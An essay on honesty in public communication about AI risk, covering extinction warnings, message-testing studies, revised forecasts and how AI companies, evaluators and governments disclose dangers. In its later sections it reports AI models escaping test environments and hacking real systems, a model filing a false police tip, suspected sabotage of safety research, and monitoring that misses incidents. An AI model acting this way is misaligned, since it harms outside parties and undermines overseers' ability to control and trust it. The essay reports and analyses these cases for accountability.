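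In Britain, more politicians have been willing to take a public position. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. Experts had told the group that politicians would not be receptive to these subjects. The experts were evidently too pessimistic, though a critic commenting on the post doubted that MPs' signatures showed the approach was working. Signing a statement is much easier for an MP than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

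Soares suggests that speakers ask whether they have named the main danger and said how serious they think it is. A speaker can pass this test without sharing his views. One reader who disagreed with much of his post still agreed that people with milder fears should state them without embarrassment. But someone who thinks the danger is large fails the test if she says it deserves attention "even if" the chance is tiny. Another reader noted that many people have learned to dismiss arguments from tiny chances as a trick, so she may lose credibility by trying to sound moderate.

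### The charge of scaremongering

Critics often accuse AI researchers of exaggerating the danger. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described warnings of extinction as "fearmongering". If scientists frighten people with unsupported claims and the disaster doesn't come, the public may stop believing scientists about other dangers too.

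People who sincerely hold high estimates of the risk can reply that keeping quiet would deceive the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares them to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would not want her to withhold that estimate.

This is a good answer to the charge of lying, but a sincere person can still mislead people about how many others share her view. In a survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments are discussed later in this section, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but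 that experts fell into two camps, depending on whether they saw AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. A scientist who puts the risk at 70% should therefore say that this is her own estimate and that many colleagues' figures are much lower. Otherwise, people who trust science as an institution may assume that scientists in general share her opinion.

Newcomers are especially likely to rely on the person giving the warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion about Soares and Yudkowsky's book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs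 and none raised it. The audience chose to come, and nobody knows whether the change lasted. Newcomers may have had more to learn, but they were also the least able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

Nobody seems to have measured whether extinction warnings have reduced trust in science. The research on tornado warnings suggests that honest false alarms do only limited harm, but a tornado forecaster can follow a false alarm with a correct warning within days. It may take years before anyone can tell whether a warning of extinction was right.

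### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

The *Nature* editorial also reflected a common fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake images. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this argument and questions its steps. In one version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, and investment needn't stop anyone from dealing with those harms.

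Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction among readers in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its immediate harms, some about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks.

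The extinction headlines led people to rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing catastrophe on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought much more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

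This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one AI risk leaves people less worried about others. But the participants read a few headlines once, in 2024, and answered immediately. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction talk could still affect what institutions fund and regulate. Survey respondents can worry about every risk at once, but a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose which risks it addresses.

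### Which messages move people?

If extinction warnings don't move people to act, campaigners have a reason to talk about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking from four messages each time the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

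The method shows which messages people prefer but not how many people would act on them, so a message can come last and still persuade some people to sign a petition. The researchers also didn't measure whether people believed the messages or trusted the senders. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

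Stories may help make a danger feel real. Tabi Ward led an experiment, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (2023), in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone killed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. A vivid story can therefore raise concern without giving readers any evidence that the danger is likely.

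In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested speeches on small groups of conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions with dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first speech cited the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second speech instead described a recent incident in which, by the firm's account, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Many participants who had thought catastrophe far-fetched now found it plausible. The firm doesn't say how many people took part, and it also changed other parts of the speech, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

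### When does a frame become a palter?

Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then using the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks. This order isn't dishonest, because listeners hear about every danger before they decide, and a teacher would also begin with what the class already knows. But being right about job losses doesn't make a speaker much more likely to be right about superintelligence, so she needs separate evidence for that. She can use the incident with the escaped model as some of that evidence, as long as she doesn't suggest that it came close to killing anyone.

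Trippenbach and colleagues go further and want campaigners to mobilise people around everyday harms, then turn that support into rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. A parent who supports audits because a chatbot encouraged suicide would get audits that might prevent another death, so she has no obvious complaint. But a campaigner might present a bill to her as a child safety bill when most of its cost comes from rules to stop AI escaping human control. Even if everything he says about children is true, he is paltering, because he knows she would think differently about the cost if she knew what it was for.

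Annette Baier's test for trust relationships is a practical way to tell these cases apart. The campaigner can ask whether the parent would still trust him if she read his strategy memo. She probably wouldn't mind learning that he talked about children first because most people care about them, but she might well mind learning that he thought the danger to children was minor and was using it to get her signature.

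In the first round of the Engagious tests, people supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the same is true of the wider public, campaigners have less to gain from exaggerating or hiding their fears. They can argue for the rules by pointing to everyday harms, and also say that they fear something worse, without losing many supporters who don't share that fear.

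People who warn about AI have a growing incentive to be dramatic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a shift from persuading elite institutions to paying popular video creators. For example, ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube science series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Viewers usually can't ask how likely a disaster is, as an official at a briefing can, so the video needs to include an estimate.

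### Forecasts that may fail

An honest warning about AI may turn out to be wrong, and it can then look like a lie told to frighten people. Forecasters can make the two easier to tell apart by stating probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening but says 80% to get people's attention. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If 40% is correct, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Saying 80% raises it to 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.40.

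Suppose a researcher thinks each of several events has a 40% chance of happening but tells the public 80%. A single outcome shows little, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. But if she makes 20 such forecasts and her private estimates are accurate, about 8 of the events will happen instead of the 16 she led people to expect. A sincere but overconfident forecaster would have the same poor record, so the record can't show that she lied. How she revises her forecasts is better evidence. When events move slowly, a sincere forecaster has a reason to lower her estimates, while someone who exaggerates for effect would rather not tell people that the danger is further off.

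The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has an unusually full public record. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The following February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and slower growth in computing power and staff might delay it further.

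Their later forecasts moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses" and added another method. The largest change came in November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), and was to the forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

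| Date | What the group published | Effect on expected dates |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027* (revised to about 75% in July) | Later than the scenario |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | A new method gave much the same dates | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown | Much earlier |

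The February report is the best evidence of sincerity, because it weakened the group's own most famous warning, but it doesn't show that the November forecast is right. That forecast relies heavily on an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), METR estimated that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. The public version leaves out some of the evidence on what caused the speed-up, so outsiders have to trust METR on part of it. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical of the new dates.

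Lifland and colleagues told readers that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, and they asked for corrections. They also estimated the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, with answers ranging from 35% to 65%. If that doesn't happen, the author who said 35% will have correctly considered it less likely than not, and the one who said 65% won't have been badly wrong. News reports often leave out these probabilities. The headline of Croxton's Defense One article, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), included the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which would be true whether the chance was 5% or 65%.

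Even a careful record of forecasts has limits. Forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together, since one year of slow progress can make them all wrong, so 20 forecasts may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Nobody can score an estimate of the chance of extinction in the same way, because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened. People can judge such an estimate only by its arguments and by how well the forecaster predicts the steps that should come before extinction.

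The condition in the November forecast could also become an excuse. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the group could say that companies had slowed down, and almost any delay might seem to count as a slowdown. The group could prevent this by stating now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, before the forecast no longer applied.

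## How openly do AI companies and governments report danger?

AI companies test models that nobody else has used, so the public depends on what they choose to report. Outsiders can more easily check the reasoning of independent forecasters, who work mostly from public evidence. Companies can profit from alarm, which can make a product sound impressive, and from reassurance, which can keep it on sale. Governments increasingly test models too, and they have voters and foreign rivals to think about. A company or official who leaves something out may be deceiving people, keeping dangerous information from criminals, or failing to notice a problem, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which.

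### Is the alarm just marketing?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in plausible English. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it was releasing only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and spam. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear.

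OpenAI's warning about the misuse of GPT-2 proved mostly wrong for that model. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model, built with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People did later use much better models to produce spam and scams in bulk, so the company was closer to right about where the technology was heading. OpenAI had also called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it might be mistaken. Although the company benefited from the publicity, this hedging suggests an honest false alarm rather than a lie.

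Anthropic faced the same charge in April 2026, when it kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Critics suspected a sales pitch, and calling a product too powerful to sell is a strong advertisement for it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later listed the delay among decisions that had helped safety at a cost to the business. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to a critic and agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

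A decision that loses a company money is better evidence of sincerity than a press release. But outsiders can't see what Anthropic would have earned from a wider release, so other people's tests of the model are more useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over its small, weakly defended practice network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

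These tests favored the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the ability Anthropic had described was evidently real, and it improved quickly. The tests can't show how much harm a general release in April would have done. OpenAI's eventual release of GPT-2 showed that its fears about that model were excessive. When a company restricts a model and nothing terrible happens, the restriction may have worked or been unnecessary.

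### When the reassurance is right but the reasons aren't

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models. One section rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means an AI pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The company rated this risk as low, which was an increase from its previous rating of "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out.

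In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or the company's safeguards. The low risk therefore didn't show that the training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

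The reviewers had also read a private version of the report, which included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, explains that these examples led them to think that models were more likely to sabotage safety research, and that the monitoring was weaker, than the public version implied. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

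The public version's main conclusion wasn't deceptive, since reviewers who had seen the missing examples reached the same one. But its readers would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold details, because an exact account of what a monitor misses could help someone get past it. But it could have said in one sentence, without those details, that the monitor had performed worse than readers would suppose. It did let the reviewers publish that fact, although it had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say it cut nothing.

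There had been a similar disagreement about an earlier Anthropic report, which said there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but said the evidence in the report didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Someone who trusted the report would have ended up with a true belief, but through luck as much as good evidence.

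### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wording. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its best estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

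Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out a doubt the company had written down. Brown and de Barra call this "uncertainty laundering" when health bodies do it. Anthropic may have thought the doubt too slight to mention, but the exact speed-up mattered because the company had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July.

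### Accidents that came to light late

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests of their hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

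Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but missed some. It found a fourth break-in, from January, while gathering transcripts to show METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many, and found nothing else as serious. That it ran this larger search and published the result is good evidence that it wasn't trying to hide its accidents. Still, it might not have found the fourth incident so soon if it hadn't been preparing to show transcripts to outsiders.

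Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins is easier to criticise. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed them to the faulty setup "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, according to a list of complaints by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both faults in earlier documents about its models, so it had reason to consider them when it wrote to Congress. Nobody has shown that the company disbelieved what it told Congress. It may have favoured the explanation that suited it without noticing, as Lichtenstein suspects Adams did with masks. Amodei has since agreed that the company could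 have handled the matter better.

On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). On 9 October Anthropic published an account of this and other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal, but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

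Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days after its model sent it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, it then told the police in less than three weeks, which is slow for a murder inquiry but weak evidence of a cover-up. The larger failure was in monitoring. The same was true of a case Anthropic disclosed in August, in which one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months.

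A company that says it knows of no serious incidents may be telling the truth even if some went unnoticed, but its statement may lead people to think there have been none. That inference is reasonable if the company's monitoring would catch nine incidents in ten, but much weaker if it would catch only half. The company can avoid misleading people by also publishing how often its monitoring catches incidents staged by testers.

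### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can also tell outsiders what a company leaves out. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

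The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee with a genuine safety concern can still break a reasonable rule, and a company can enforce it in a way that frightens other employees. There is no good evidence that OpenAI lied about why it dismissed the researchers, or that the researchers endangered anyone.

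Even if the dismissals were fair, they may do harm by making other employees afraid to speak up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and a 60% chance that an employee would tell an outside evaluator if it were. If nobody says anything, the evaluator can lower her estimate that there is a hidden problem from 10% to about 4%. If fear reduces the chance that an employee would speak up to 20%, silence lowers her estimate only to about 8%. Fear among staff therefore hurts even an honest company, because their silence is less reassuring.

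OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing its rules about what staff may tell evaluators. Staff would then know what they were allowed to say, and if OpenAI dismissed someone for breaking the rules, an independent reviewer could check whether the evidence supported that.

### What governments say and don't say

In June 2026 an American executive order called for companies to give the government voluntary access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release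 information about its AI testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

Keeping the test questions secret would be easy to justify, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous in themselves. It is much harder to justify hiding which models the government tests, what standard they must meet and what happens to one that fails. Without that information, people can't tell whether a model is on sale because it passed, because officials ignored the result or because nobody tested it. Refusing to answer isn't lying, but it falls well short of second-order honesty, which would require the government to publish at least its rules for keeping secrets.

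The UK AI Security Institute was more open about an accident of its own. On 4 August it published a report on a test in which Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. Its report is good evidence of candour, because an agency responsible for finding dangerous behaviour has an obvious reason to keep quiet when its own test lets that behaviour affect the outside world.

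Politicians' general remarks about AI are harder to judge. Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, the Associated Press reported, and then announced a task force on superintelligence on 4 October. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been speaking to different audiences. Fauci's public statements could be compared with his emails and a diary, but no similar records of Trump's views on AI have come out. By calling the fears a hoax, however, Trump accused other people of lying, and the public record gives little support for that. The AI Futures Project, for instance, published evidence against its own most famous forecast.

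Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He had a reason to stress the danger, because he wanted other countries to sign an agreement on human control. The evidence is mixed: METR found a large speed-up at Anthropic, but mainly from AI helping human researchers, and 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic classed none of its research as fully autonomous. "Could be near" is a fair description of that evidence, as long as listeners understand it as a possibility.

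### How to keep a secret honestly

Some facts about AI are too dangerous to publish. Suppose a company finds that its model gives useful help with four of the ten steps in making a nerve agent. Publishing the steps would help poisoners, but saying the model is harmless would be a lie. The company can instead report that the model helps with four of the ten steps, and say that it is withholding which four under a rule it announced last year. An outside reviewer who has seen the steps then confirms the number and says whether anything withheld would change the conclusion.

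Withholding dangerous instructions from a report lets readers learn how dangerous the model is without learning how to use it to cause harm. They also know that something is missing and why, so the omission doesn't give them a false belief. The policy still works when it is public, because knowing that instructions are withheld doesn't reveal them.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. METR saw both the full and censored versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and concluded that the company's publicly stated reasons justified the cuts on balance (METR, 2025). For a later model, METR received a version of the sabotage report that included five passages removed from the public version (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no hidden information was important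 to its conclusions except where noted.

The same approach worked less well in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators listed which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, but said readers would have to rely on their judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa). Anthropic said it had cut confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check.

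A company may cut details from a report because they could help other laboratories build dangerous AI faster. This reason is difficult to assess because the same cuts could also help the company stay ahead of its competitors. There is no such doubt when a company removes a recipe for a nerve agent. Companies could help by labelling each passage they cut as a public danger, a trade secret or both, and letting a reviewer say whether the label is right.

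On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work at the company, much as bank examiners work inside large banks, with desks, equipment and access to internal systems. 春夏冬 sets out three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow study needs, as chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic must approve it |
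| 2 | More than at level 1 | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require cuts in categories fixed in advance |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | The same as at level 2 |

At levels 2 and 3, evaluators can also say publicly whether they think a cut was reasonable. But Anthropic makes the final decision on what falls into the protected categories. It also normally withholds customers' data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models.

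Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this amounts to real oversight. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR employees have close friends at AI companies, as METR discloses. Gyges says that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. These are strong objections to relying on METR alone but weaker objections to giving it access, since its reviewers have already published criticisms of Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, who worked on the release of GPT-2 and is now policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

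Anthropic says it wants several evaluators at the highest level, each publishing its own analysis so readers can compare them. In the long run, it would like a pooled fund or a government to pay evaluators, because a reviewer paid by a company has a reason to go easy on it. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of access, so a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.
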